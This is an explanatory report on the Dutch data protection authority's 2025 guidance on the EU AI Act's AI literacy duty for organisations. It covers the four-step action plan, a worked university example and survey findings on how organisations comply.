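# The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on AI literacy under the EU AI Act

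## The AI literacy duty and the role of the Dutch authority

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published two guides on artificial intelligence (AI) literacy in 2025. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems responsibly and to recognise their opportunities, risks and possible harm. The guides are for organisations that supply or work with AI systems, including companies, schools, municipalities and ministries. Since 2 February 2025, European Union (EU) law has required these organisations to attend to the AI literacy of their staff, but it does not prescribe a syllabus or an exam.

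The AP's first guide, *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid* ("Getting started with AI literacy"), came out just before the duty began and proposes a four-step plan. The second guide, *Building AI literacy* (2025), followed in October and develops the plan using what organisations had since told the AP about their practice. Both describe the duty in its original wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026.

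### The AI Act and the organisations it binds

The duty comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for AI across the EU to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of its requirements depend on the risk of a particular use. The Act bans some practices and imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. Article 4, on AI literacy, has no risk threshold, and the AP stresses in the second guide that the duty applies to every AI system.

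The literacy duty was also among the first parts of the Act to apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the opening chapters, which include Article 4 and most of the bans, have applied since 2 February 2025. The main rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027.

Article 4 binds providers and deployers, whose legal definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For example, a software company that sells a program for sorting job applications under its own brand is a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A hotel chain that buys the program for its personnel department to use in choosing candidates is a deployer.

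The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so Article 4 imposes duties on an employer whose staff use a chatbot at work but not on someone who asks the same chatbot for a recipe at home. The European Commission has published questions and answers on the duty, which are reproduced in AESIA's *Article 4*, a page by the Spanish AI supervisor. In one answer, the Commission says that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate must comply and should tell those employees about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to produce plausible falsehoods.

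The AP often refers loosely to organisations that "develop or use" AI. This phrase is easier to read than the legal terms "provider" and "deployer", but it misses one kind of provider. A retailer that commissions a chatbot from a software company and offers it to customers under the retailer's own name is a provider, even if none of its staff helped develop the chatbot. It may well be a deployer too, if its employees work with the chatbot.

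### Article 4, clause by clause

The original Article 4 was a single long sentence, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 4* page. It opens by naming who must act: "Providers and deployers of AI systems". Importers and distributors, which the Act also calls "operators", have no literacy duty unless they also provide or use AI themselves. The duty has no minimum size, and the Act's definitions include individuals and public authorities, so it covers a self-employed consultant with one AI tool as well as a ministry with dozens.

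These parties had to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent," that the people concerned were AI literate. The words "to their best extent", in the Dutch text *zoveel als mogelijk* ("as far as possible"), made this a duty of effort. An organisation that trained its people seriously, within its means, could comply even if one employee went on misreading a tool's output. The AP notes in the first guide that the measures an organisation needs to take depend partly on its financial means, and that large organisations will probably have more to spend than small ones.

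Elsewhere the AP is less careful with this qualifier. In the body of the first guide, it tells organisations that they must ensure sufficient AI literacy, and the words "as far as possible" appear only in an endnote quoting Article 4. The second guide omits them, as does the Commission's plain-language summary of the article. Someone who read only the guides would have thought the original duty was somewhat stricter than it was.

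The standard to aim for was "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but the Act does not define "sufficient". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the Act, has declined to set strict requirements. In the answers that AESIA reproduces, it explains that the subject is broad and the technology changes quickly. The AP likewise holds that no single set of measures suits everyone. In its first guide, it acknowledges that the law does not list the measures to take, so complying demands a good deal of maturity and creativity from organisations. It also acknowledges that the factors in the Act still need to be worked out in more detail before they offer enough guidance. The four-step plan is the AP's first attempt to do this.

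Article 4's literacy duty covers an organisation's staff and "other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems" on its behalf. The Commission takes the duty to cover any staff who deal directly with an AI system. The "other persons" are not on the payroll but fall broadly within the organisation's remit. The Commission's examples are a contractor, a service provider and a client, and the AP repeats all three in the second guide. The client is an odd example because a client usually receives a service rather than performing it, and neither the Commission nor the AP explains when a client would operate an AI system on a supplier's behalf.

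The rest of the sentence lists the circumstances that an organisation had to weigh when it chose its measures:

- What the people who work with the system already know, from their technical knowledge, experience, education and training. The Commission accepts that someone with a degree or experience in AI development will normally count as literate without further steps. It adds that this depends on the tool and on the person's qualification, and that such specialists may still have things to learn about the law or ethics.
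- The context in which the organisation will use the system. A translation tool calls for less caution with a canteen menu than with a patient's medication instructions.
- The people or groups on whom the organisation will use it. Staff who use AI to assess schoolchildren or job applicants need to understand what a wrong output could do to them.

The AP adds two factors, the degree of risk and the resources available, which Article 4 does not mention by name. Both fit the article's wording, since risk follows largely from the context and the people affected, and resources bear on what an organisation's "best extent" can be. The AP's rule of thumb is that staff who work with riskier systems need to know more. The Commission also tells organisations to consider risk, along with their role as provider or deployer.

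### What counts as AI literacy

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of what AI can offer, its risks and the harm it may cause. The definition takes into account each group's rights and obligations under the Act. The 2026 amendment did not change this definition.

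The AP paraphrases AI literacy as having the right skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI systems *responsibly*. This is slightly more demanding than "informed", because a person can know a tool's risks and still use it badly. In its first guide, the AP adds that AI literacy has social, ethical and practical sides as well as a technical one. Employees should know, for instance, how to interpret a system's output and how decisions they make with it affect the people concerned, so teaching them only how to operate the system would not be enough.

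The definition of AI literacy includes affected persons, but the duty in Article 4 concerns only the literacy of staff and others who act for an organisation. According to the Commission, affected persons benefit indirectly because literate staff apply the Act's other rules better.

A second open question is whether Article 4 applies directly to companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build chatbots and similar products. Cabral (2025), in a legal commentary, observes that the article appears to apply directly only to AI systems. Model makers would then contribute indirectly, through the information they must give to companies that build on their models. Cabral argues that this reading fails when the definition in Article 3 is properly considered. The question matters little to most readers of the AP's guides, since an ordinary employer uses finished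 systems.

### Two cases

Suppose an insurer hires an agency worker for its claims desk and gives her access to an AI tool that flags suspicious claims. The insurer is the deployer, because the tool is used under its authority. The worker is not its employee, but she uses the tool on its behalf, so the insurer's duty under the original Article 4 extended to her AI literacy. According to the Commission's text, as reproduced by AESIA, she needs the skills for the task just as an employee would. The Commission says that whether the insurer should also put this in its contract with the agency depends on the type of system and the risk. If the agency has its own AI system, for example to match workers to vacancies, it is also a deployer and has to attend to the AI literacy of the people who run that system.

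When a resident applies to his municipality for financial support, caseworkers may use an AI system to help assess the application. Article 4 gives the resident no right to instruction, because he neither works for the municipality nor operates the system for it. However, the municipality must consider the people on whom it uses the system when it decides what its caseworkers should know. In its first guide, the AP goes further, calling basic knowledge of AI desirable or even necessary for citizens, above all where AI plays a part in decisions that may have consequences for them. This is a view about what Dutch society needs, and an employer or municipality would not breach Article 4 by failing to act on it.

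### Why a privacy regulator took this on

The AP's core task is to supervise respect for fundamental rights when organisations process personal data. Since January 2023 it has also been the country's coordinating supervisor of algorithms and AI, which helps explain why a data protection authority wrote a guide to staff training. The AP sets out the reasons for such a role in *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* ("Democratic control of algorithms and AI"), a February 2025 position paper to the Dutch Senate. Most existing supervision covers a single sector, application or field of law, whereas AI spreads across all of them, so someone has to look for risks that sectors share and get the supervisors to work together. The supervisors have had a joint forum for this since May 2023, and it had met more than ten times by the time of the paper.

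Within the AP, the work falls to the Department for the Coordination of Algorithms (DCA, from its Dutch initials). *What you need to know about AI literacy* (Digital Government, 2026), a Dutch government page, attributes the guidance on AI literacy to this department, though it translates the name as "Algorithm Coordination Directorate". The DCA called for public input on manipulative, deceptive and exploitative AI systems, with answers due by 17 November 2024 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It did the same for AI literacy in April 2025.

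In the AP's own research on how municipalities keep control of their algorithms, councillors named a lack of AI literacy as one of the things that kept them from scrutinising the municipality properly. This gap lies largely outside Article 4, because a councillor who only oversees the use of AI does not operate it on the municipality's behalf. The AP also goes beyond the legal duty in its first guide, where it recommends AI literacy for certain algorithmic processes that do not qualify as AI systems under the Act and says it wants politicians, policymakers and supervisors to have a high level of knowledge. Organisations that use the guides to find out what the law requires have to separate these recommendations from the duty itself.

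As coordinating supervisor, the AP called it "a first priority" to make organisations aware of the importance of AI literacy. It promised to collect and share knowledge through examples of good practice and meetings, and said its main message would be that organisations must act of their own accord. In describing its part in the AI Act, the AP said it contributes to supervision and its preparation, but did not claim the power to enforce Article 4.

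The AP also reports on AI risks twice a year, and *In het kort* (2025), its summary of the fourth report, lists AI literacy as one of five subjects. The summary's ratings are more mixed than the urgency of the guides suggests. The AP rated trust in AI, attention to it and knowledge about it in Dutch society as "on course", but marked the registration of algorithms and AI systems as needing extra attention. Registration matters for AI literacy because an organisation without a record of its AI systems can hardly know whom to train.

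### The publications of 2025

The AP's work on AI literacy that year ran as follows:

- **30 January:** the first guide, "Getting started with AI literacy".
- **12 February:** the fourth AI risk report, with the first guide as an annex.
- **April:** the call for input, in which the AP asked organisations how they approach AI literacy.
- **June:** the seminar "Working together on AI literacy" and the first results of the call.
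- **October:** the second guide, "Building AI literacy".

The AP's first guide is labelled "February 2025", but its second guide dates the first to January. Both dates are right. The AP's announcement, *Getting started with AI literacy* (2025), dates from 30 January, and the February label matches the risk report to which the AP annexed the guide. A letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), dates that report to 12 February. PONT Data&Privacy's *First results call for AI literacy* (2025) dates the first results to 27 June. The Dutch government drew attention to the second guide on 27 October in Digital Government's *AI literacy* (2025).

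## The four-step action plan

The AP's multi-year action plan has four steps: identify, set goals, implement and evaluate. After the evaluation, the organisation returns to the first step, because its AI tools and staff will have changed by then. The AP introduced the plan in January 2025 as a first structure for taking action, not an exhaustive list or a checklist.

The second guide keeps the four steps but is firmer in tone. In the first, a plan "can help", whereas in the second the AP "expects" organisations to have an overview of their AI systems and to take certain points into account. The law did not change between the two guides, and Article 4 has never required this particular plan, so an organisation can also comply by building its staff's AI literacy in another way.

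### What the board settles first

The AP sets four preconditions for the plan: the board must adopt it, fund it, assign responsibility for carrying it out and schedule regular progress reports. Without this backing, whoever runs the plan can do little, since an inventory needs every department's cooperation and training takes up working hours.

In practice, the work often starts with an employee who sees that AI literacy matters, reads up on it and raises it with colleagues or managers. The AP calls this a valuable starting point but says that lasting results also need direction from management. An effort that depends on one employee may well end when that person changes jobs.

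The AP suggests that organisations, especially large ones, appoint an AI officer so that departments do not leave the work to each other. This is optional, and a small firm can instead give the task to its office manager, provided the manager gets time for it.

### Step 1: identify

The organisation begins by listing every AI system it uses. The AP suggests starting from the register of personal data processing that organisations keep under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That register is unlikely to be complete, because it doesn't cover tools that handle no personal data and may omit chatbots that employees have started using on their own. In the AP's example, a project manager called Sandra has to register all the AI systems at a company that has no overview of them. For each system, she notes the risk level, the possible effects, and which employees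 work with it and in what role.

The organisation should focus its risk assessment on what a system could do to people and society. The second guide specifies effects on fundamental rights, safety and health. For the inventory, the AP now also wants organisations to record what each system is for and ask whether that purpose is desirable, which may lead them to stop using a tool. They should also record their opportunities and ambitions with AI, and how autonomous each system is. A mistake is easier to catch when a program drafts a letter for a clerk to check than when it sends the letter itself.

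The English version of the second guide is misleading on autonomy. It calls for more attention to AI literacy "by affected individuals" as a system becomes more autonomous, which sounds like the people the system helps make decisions about. The Dutch original, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), has *betrokken personen* ("people involved"), which it also uses for those who work with the system, and that meaning fits Article 4 better.

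The last part of the step is a baseline measurement of what employees know and can do. The AP suggests a survey across the whole organisation, which can be repeated later to check for improvement. If the survey only asks people how well they understand AI, it measures their confidence as much as their knowledge. A short practical task, such as finding the mistakes in a chatbot's answer, takes more work to set up but gives the organisation more information. The AP leaves this choice open. It also advises collecting existing policies and measures on AI literacy so that the plan can build on them.

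Gaps in an inventory are usually discovered when someone is found using a system that is not on it. It is harder to notice that nobody has recorded a system's risk level. In an article on smaller companies, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but few have an approved decision. Saying "it is just a chatbot" is not enough to establish the risk level, because a chatbot that answers employees' general questions is a different case from a system that ranks job applicants.

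### Step 2: set goals

The higher a system's risk, the sooner the organisation should attend to the people who work with it. The organisation then decides what knowledge and tools staff in each role need. The AP expects employees who work with a system to know how it works and what its risks are, while their colleagues need to know only that the organisation uses it and why. Even that is useful, because a complaints handler who does not know that an AI system played a part in a decision will not think to check its output.

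In the second guide, the AP also recommends a centre of expertise or a specialist who can answer employees' questions, and a working culture in which employees dare to admit mistakes. Organisations that answered the AP's call for input stressed the need to build AI literacy into existing roles and programmes, such as cybersecurity training. This should also cost less than a separate programme.

HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, uses a similar division in its staff profile for digital and data skills. The profile combines a base for everyone with parts for specific functions, such as teaching and research or support services, and has basic, advanced and expert levels.

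The AP wants goals to be concrete and measurable. "Every caseworker can explain when to set the system's advice aside" is harder to check than "All staff complete the online course", but it is much closer to what the organisation needs because it measures understanding rather than attendance. These are the organisation's own targets. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 4 has stated that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of AI literacy for any individual.

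For high-risk systems, the organisation must also plan for a separate duty under Article 26(2). The article, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its current wording, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The AP's second guide mentions the skills, training and support but leaves out the authority. This omission is unfortunate because a well-trained employee who is not allowed to overrule a system cannot really oversee it. IAPP reports that teams tend to point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and assume that is enough.

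The AP described this duty in the present tense in October 2025, but it does not apply yet. Under the EU's amending regulation, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a system is already on the market or in service by the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

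The AP does not want organisations to wait for these dates. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP advises certain organisations to prepare now for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which they must carry out before using high-risk systems from December 2027. An organisation that has done the first two steps properly will already have some of the information it needs for it.

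### Step 3: implement

This step is mostly training. The AP distinguishes general training, which raises awareness of the ethical, technical and legal sides of AI, from specialist training for employees who work with AI systems, buy them or make decisions about them. An organisation that can't afford both should choose using the order of priority from step 2. A specialist course for ten people who use a risky system is more urgent than a general course for a thousand others.

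The second guide adds that board members need sufficient knowledge of how AI works and of its risks and opportunities, besides putting AI literacy on their agenda and paying for it. The AP also says that the approach should normally be part of a wider AI strategy, and it suggests a working group drawn from several departments. In the first guide's example, the company writes a document called "How do we deal with AI?", which every department should treat as a priority. A company can easily write such a document and then ignore it, so it is weak evidence of progress unless staff can say what it changed in their work.

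The AP also asks organisations to be open about their use of AI, internally and publicly, so that employees and others involved can look at it critically. Employees are unlikely to report a tool's mistakes if their employer hides the tool from them. Organisations should also keep records of their approach and progress.

This step can fail even when attendance is high. For example, if the course covers AI in general but staff use one particular program, they may still not know what to do with its output.

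### Step 4: evaluate

The organisation now checks regularly whether it is meeting its goals. The AP lists periodic reports, internal or external audits and repeated measurements as ways to do this. In its example, the company surveys employees every year to find out whether its measures have improved the skills each role requires. An external audit costs more than a survey but does not depend on employees judging themselves. The organisation includes the results in management reports and uses them to set new goals.

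Both guides also list an analysis of "residual risk" but don't explain the term. It usually means the risk that remains after an organisation has taken measures to reduce it. If trained staff keep missing a system's errors, more training may not help, and the organisation may have to restrict the system or stop using it.

In the second guide, the AP adds control over an organisation's use of AI, because growing use calls for more mature AI literacy. The two Dutch intelligence services are developing and applying AI faster than they are putting in place the accompanying rules, safeguards and AI literacy, according to *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), a notice from their oversight committee, CTIVD. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so the finding does not imply a breach of Article 4. An ordinary employer could detect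 the same problem by comparing the number of systems in its inventory with the number for which it has trained anyone.

### A university works through the plan

The AP's most useful example is a university that uses AI in two very different ways. A lecturer prepares teaching material with generative AI, and human resources (HR) staff use an online assessment that profiles applicants to help select students for a prestigious programme. (The AP's example gives this task to HR, which may seem odd.) The AP uses the example only for setting goals. This section applies it to all four steps, and all the numbers are invented.

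The university's inventory shows that 40 lecturers use generative AI for teaching material and that six HR staff use the assessment. The lecturers can correct a faulty handout before class, so the university rates this use as low-risk. The assessment is different because the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists systems that determine admission to education as high-risk. The Act makes exceptions, such as for a system that only does preparatory work for an assessment. However, under the rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The university therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that the assessment only prepares a decision by its staff.

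The university gives each group a short practical task to set the baseline. Sixteen of the 40 lecturers find the errors planted in an AI-written handout. Two of the six HR staff can explain what an applicant's score does and does not show, and when to disregard it.

The university then sets its goals. The AP says the lecturer should understand how the tool produces information and realise that this information can contain prejudices and falsehoods. In its later vision on generative AI, the AP adds that an application should have a clear purpose and that organisations should weigh the risks before using it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). The university therefore permits the tool for drafting material but not for processing students' personal data. It wants 32 lecturers to pass the task within a year.

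All six HR staff have to pass, because an applicant can lose a place through a mistake. The AP says only that staff must know enough about the risks and the correct use of the system. In its report on AI in recruitment, it criticises online assessments that show employers more detailed results than candidates, who then find it hard or even impossible to contest them. This suggests, more specifically, that the HR staff should know which results an applicant can see and be able to explain the rest.

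To implement the plan, the university gives HR two half-days of practice cases and runs a two-hour workshop in which lecturers check their own handouts. The board tells applicants that the university uses the assessment. The board also prepares the university for the oversight duty by naming one HR employee who may overrule a score.

After a year, the university repeats the tasks:

| Group | Task | Passed at baseline | Target | Passed after a year |
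|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lecturers | Find the errors in an AI-written handout | 16 | 32 | 30 |
| 6 HR staff | Explain a score and when to set it aside | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The lecturers are two short of their target, which the university can accept for a low-risk use. The sixth HR employee stops handling admissions until she has had more training. In the same month, the university learns from a survey that seven lecturers have begun marking essays with a tool that is not in the inventory. Marks matter more to students than handouts, so the university returns to step 1 and puts this tool at the top of its list. Even if all six HR employees understand the admissions assessment perfectly, it may still put some applicants at a disadvantage. The board has to consider this residual risk and decide whether to keep using the assessment.

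### Is the plan too general?

The plan lists many tasks but does not specify how much of each is enough. Neither guide recommends a number of training hours, a passing score or a fixed interval between audits. The first guide's examples involve a university and a company with several departments, and neither guide has an example of a business with three employees. PBLQ (2025) wrote a white paper on AI literacy in Dutch government organisations, hoping to add to knowledge about how to put the duty into practice. The AP and the Commission had both called for such knowledge.

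The AP again answers that no single set of measures fits everyone and that the effort depends on risks and means. It adds that organisations are best placed to judge what they need. This is a convincing argument against a standard course, since the university's lecturers and HR staff would have learned little from the same one. It is less helpful to a small employer who wants to know when she has done enough.

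By the AP's own factors, a three-person translation agency that uses one chatbot for first drafts could keep its action plan short. The owner could write down the tool, its purpose and its risks on a single page, and ask her two colleagues to correct a faulty translation. They could spend an afternoon on typical errors and on keeping clients' texts confidential, and she could schedule a repeat for the next year. She would then have followed all four steps at almost no cost. This is a reasonable reading of the guides, but they contain no example that confirms it.

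*Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma* ("Blueprint for an AI literacy programme"; van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch interior ministry template from August, offers more detail. It has seven phases. An organisation goes through preparation, analysis, design and launch once, then repeats execution, evaluation and redesign. For each phase, a table lists actions, tools and intended results. The analysis phase, for example, groups employees by high, medium or low risk and refers to a self-assessment for the baseline. The design phase adds performance indicators for each group, with an owner and a reporting schedule.

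The blueprint also goes further than the AP on training. Van Ham and colleagues consider one-off sessions on the "opportunities and risks" of AI, or on writing prompts, insufficient. They want a continuous programme about the systems the organisation actually uses. Their programme trains "AI champions", employees who promote AI literacy in their teams. The AP mentions procurement officers only in passing, but the same group made a separate factsheet for them, *Factsheet AI-geletterdheid voor inkopers* (2025).

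A ministry or a large municipality could turn the blueprint into a project plan fairly quickly. It would not help the translation agency much, because it adds tasks but still sets no minimum. According to the blueprint, the descriptions are as general as possible because organisations differ so much, and it gives no cost estimate for the same reason.

EU lawmakers took the objection about small organisations seriously, acknowledging in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that strict literacy obligations do not suit every organisation and add a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The new Article 4, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires the Commission and the member states to support organisations' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. The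 translation agency's owner would find an example for a firm of that size more useful than a longer list of steps.

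## What organisations told the authority

The AP called for input two months after the literacy duty began. It discussed the first responses at its June seminar and used them again in the second guide, which has two charts and a few observations about practice.

### The call and the June seminar

Responding to the call was voluntary. Organisations could answer only "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to at least two questions, on whether AI literacy was on the agenda at board level and whether they monitored it. They presumably also described their practice in their own words, because the AP reports worries and habits that fixed answers could not have captured.

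The AP does not say in the second guide how many organisations responded, how large they were, which sectors they came from or when the call closed. Without the number of respondents, a reader cannot tell whether 11% means five organisations or fifty. The AP mentions education and services only as areas where the use of generative AI is growing.

According to PONT Data&Privacy, the AP released the first results in June as practical inspiration for organisations designing their own approach, and promised to publish more later in the year. Whether the respondents were typical matters little for that purpose, because a hospital that wants to train its nurses can learn from one workable example even if few other hospitals have done the same. It matters much more once the AP publishes percentages, which readers may mistake for national figures.

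### The worry about box-ticking

Around April 2025, the AP's senior adviser Niels Kohnstamm had also led a smaller session with organisations on getting started with AI literacy. ECP's *Break-out sessie* summarises the discussion. ECP is a Dutch platform where government, companies and civil society groups discuss digital technology.

Someone at the session warned that without clear frameworks, AI literacy could become just a checklist. ECP does not say whether this was Kohnstamm or a participant. The proposed remedy was to make AI literacy part of the organisation's culture and to involve the board, employees, HR, the works council and suppliers. Another conclusion was that organisations should start with something concrete they can expand, such as a yearly action plan.

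The warning is reasonable, but the remedy is not entirely convincing. An organisation can involve the works council just to tick a box, as easily as it can with an online course. A yearly plan helps only if someone checks whether employees have learned from it.

Participants also compared small and large organisations. According to ECP, examples from practice suggested that smaller organisations are often more agile, while larger ones need a deep change of culture. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later observed in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, its February 2026 report on AI risks, that smaller organisations more often lag behind in responsible AI use because they have limited capacity to manage new technology. Both observations may be right, since a firm of five can quickly agree on rules for its chatbot but may have nobody with the time to work out what those rules should be.

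### What the two charts show

PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide* (2025), an article on a marketing news site, matches the percentages in the AP's charts to the answers as follows:

| Question | Yes | Somewhat | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI literacy on the agenda at board level? | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Does the organisation monitor AI literacy? | 22% | 45% | 33% |

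The AP writes that only a small part of the organisations monitor AI literacy, which supports this reading of the second chart. It must be counting only those that answered "yes", because two thirds of respondents did some monitoring if "somewhat" is included.

The English version of the guide asks whether AI literacy is on the agenda at "the administrative levels", which readers could mistake for office administration. The Dutch original uses *bestuurlijke lagen*, meaning the levels that govern an organisation.

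More organisations had AI literacy firmly on the board's agenda (54%) than fully monitored it (22%), and more did not monitor it at all (33%) than left it off the agenda entirely (11%). If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 32% had it firmly on the agenda without fully monitoring it, and at least 22% had given it some place on the agenda without monitoring it at all.

A gap like this is unsurprising so soon after the duty began, because a board has to discuss a programme before anyone can measure its results. It would be more worrying if the gap persisted, because a board with no information about progress cannot tell whether it is spending its money well.

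Neither question is very demanding. A board that discussed AI literacy once, for ten minutes, could truthfully answer "yes" to the first. The AP does not define "somewhat", so one organisation may have used it to describe a yearly staff survey and another to describe a manager's general impression. The charts also don't show what employees know.

### Early efforts and the fear of losing control

The AP's written findings help explain the low figure for monitoring. Organisations were still working out how to measure AI literacy and its effects, and trying out baseline measurements and evaluation formats. Many were still setting up or developing their whole approach.

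AI literacy often starts with one interested employee, yet 54% of respondents had it on the board's agenda. These findings are compatible if the employee's efforts brought the subject to the board, but the AP does not report how often that happened.

According to the AP, organisations increasingly see the urgency of controlling their use of AI. In education and services, for example, they more often use chatbots to answer questions from students or clients. The AP also noticed some reluctance, which it says is possibly due to a "fear of losing control", meaning the concern that employees use AI without enough oversight, rules or guidance.

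This fear can lead an employer to ban the tools, which may make employees hide their use, or to find out what employees use and teach them to use it properly. The AP takes the second approach in its plan, since it starts with an inventory and asks for a culture in which people can admit mistakes. Banning a particular tool can still make sense if the risk is too high.

Respondents wanted to build AI literacy into decision-making and compliance work as well as existing training. This is practical, especially for organisations that already struggle to get staff to attend courses. But AI could end up as one slide in a security course, which might teach employees to keep confidential data out of a chatbot but not how to judge its answers.

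The AP gives no counts for these findings, only words such as "often". The findings are best read like the interviews in PBLQ's white paper, in which the consultancy asked nine organisations how they were getting started. So few interviews can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, but not how common those problems are.

The AP also concludes that the approach to AI literacy is developing less rapidly than AI itself, which its evidence does not really support. This may well be true, but a single round of answers shows only where organisations stood in spring 2025. To measure how fast they were moving, the AP would have to put the same questions to comparable organisations again, which it could do in the survey it announced for 2026.

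### Why the figures are probably too favourable

The AP assumes that many of the organisations that responded are frontrunners. An organisation with an AI literacy programme has something to report and probably an employee who wants to report it, while one that has never heard of Article 4 is unlikely to notice the call for responses.

Differences in response rates can greatly distort survey results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 organisations have AI literacy on the board's agenda. If 30% of them respond but only 5% of the other 800 do, the regulator receives 60 responses from the first group and 40 from the second. The share with AI literacy on the agenda would then be 60% among respondents, compared with 20% among all 1,000 organisations.

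Nobody knows the real response rates, so the AP's figures cannot be corrected in this way. But the shares that answered "yes" are probably higher than among Dutch organisations as a whole, and the shares that answered "no" lower. Some organisations may also have chosen the more flattering answer because they were describing their compliance to a regulator.

The bias could be smaller because some organisations may have responded when they were struggling and hoped for help, and an employee who has spent months trying to interest the board may judge it harshly. These effects are unlikely to outweigh the influence of the frontrunners, especially as the AP, which has seen the responses, expects them to give too favourable a picture.

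Only 22% of respondents fully monitored AI literacy, and the share among all organisations was probably lower, because the respondents probably include many frontrunners. The 54% figure is less informative, because it does not show that most Dutch boards had discussed the subject.

The AP's February 2026 report also suggests that the respondents' difficulties were not unusual. It describes Dutch organisations that are developing their own frameworks and pilots but remain unsure how to classify their AI systems, how to organise internal governance and what they have to document. It also finds that the maturity of AI use varies greatly between organisations and sectors, so an average would hide much of that variation even if the sample were representative.

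### A representative survey of employers

UWV, the Dutch public agency for employment and employee insurance, published better figures on a related question in March 2026, in *AI-gebruik blijft stijgen, begeleiding blijft achter* ("AI use keeps rising, guidance lags behind"). A research firm approached about 18,600 workplaces between September and December 2025 and got answers from 3,551 of them, mostly by telephone. UWV weighted the results by sector and size to represent Dutch employers with at least two employees, excluding agriculture and employment agencies.

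About four in five of the workplaces approached did not take part, and weighting cannot fully correct for that. However, employers were invited to a survey about recruiting staff, and AI was only one of its four subjects. Those who were proud of their AI training had no special reason to respond, so this survey should overrepresent frontrunners much less.

UWV found that employers' use of AI had grown quickly. The share that used no AI fell from 60% in autumn 2024 to 34% a year later, while the share that used it to a reasonable or high degree doubled from 16% to 32%. The rest hardly used it.

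Of the employers that used AI, 61% guided their staff in using it. The share was 72% among those with at least 100 workers and 60% among those with fewer than 20. By sector, it ranged from 81% in information and communication to 49% in wholesale, with public administration at 80%.

"Guidance" covers a lot here. Among employers that guided their staff's current use of AI, 93% let employees learn from each other and 86% encouraged them to experiment. Fewer drew up guidelines or agreements (71%) or offered training and courses (69%). Combining these figures gives a rough picture of 100 typical employers:

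- 34 use no AI.
- 26 use AI but do not guide their staff.
- 40 use AI and guide their staff, and about 28 of these offer training or courses.

Learning from colleagues can be good training if one of them understands the tool, but it can also spread bad habits. An employer that relies on it has little idea which is happening.

Some of the 26 employers without guidance may still have met their duty because their staff already knew enough. UWV suggests that others were still looking for safe ways to use AI or had only a few employees using it. Having few users is a weak excuse, since Article 4 sets no minimum number.

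UWV also gives some support to the fear of losing control. It cites a Statistics Netherlands figure that 56% of workers use AI at work, and infers that many may do so without clear guidelines from their employer. Some employers that reported no AI use may therefore be unaware that their staff use it.

UWV's 61% and the AP's 54% measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the two surveys agree. An employer whose staff swap tips about ChatGPT counts as providing guidance in UWV's survey, but could answer "no" to both of the AP's questions. UWV's percentage also covers only employers that use AI, and it counts workplaces, so a company with several branches could appear more than once. The surveys were also about half a year apart, and AI use was rising fast at the time.

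UWV's survey gives a better estimate of how many Dutch employers help their staff use AI in any way. Only the AP asked about boards and monitoring, so its responses are still useful despite their bias. Both relied on what employers said about themselves and did not test whether employees could spot a chatbot's mistakes.

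## How compliance is shown and supervised

Under Article 4, organisations do not have to report on AI literacy or have a programme approved. They need proof only when someone asks for it, such as a regulator after an incident or a client before signing a contract. In its second guide, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) advises them to keep internal records of their approach and progress. They do not have to measure each person's level or obtain certificates. The AP took these points from the European Commission's questions and answers.

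### What a minimal file contains

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* summarises the Commission's minimum for an AI literacy programme, though the Commission has no fixed list of contents. At a minimum, an organisation should make sure its people understand AI in general, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, and take account of the risks of its particular systems. It should then use these considerations to choose measures that suit its staff's technical skills and the context.

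These measures need not be courses. However, the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warns that relying on a system's instructions for use or asking staff to read them may not be enough. Signed forms stating that staff have read the manual would therefore be weak proof of compliance.

The three-person translation agency from the discussion of the action plan could fit its file on two pages:

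- **Systems:** one chatbot for first drafts, which the agency uses as a deployer. The main risks are mistranslations and leaks of clients' texts.
- **People:** the owner, two colleagues and a freelancer who uses the chatbot for the agency in busy months. All four are experienced translators, but none knows much about AI.
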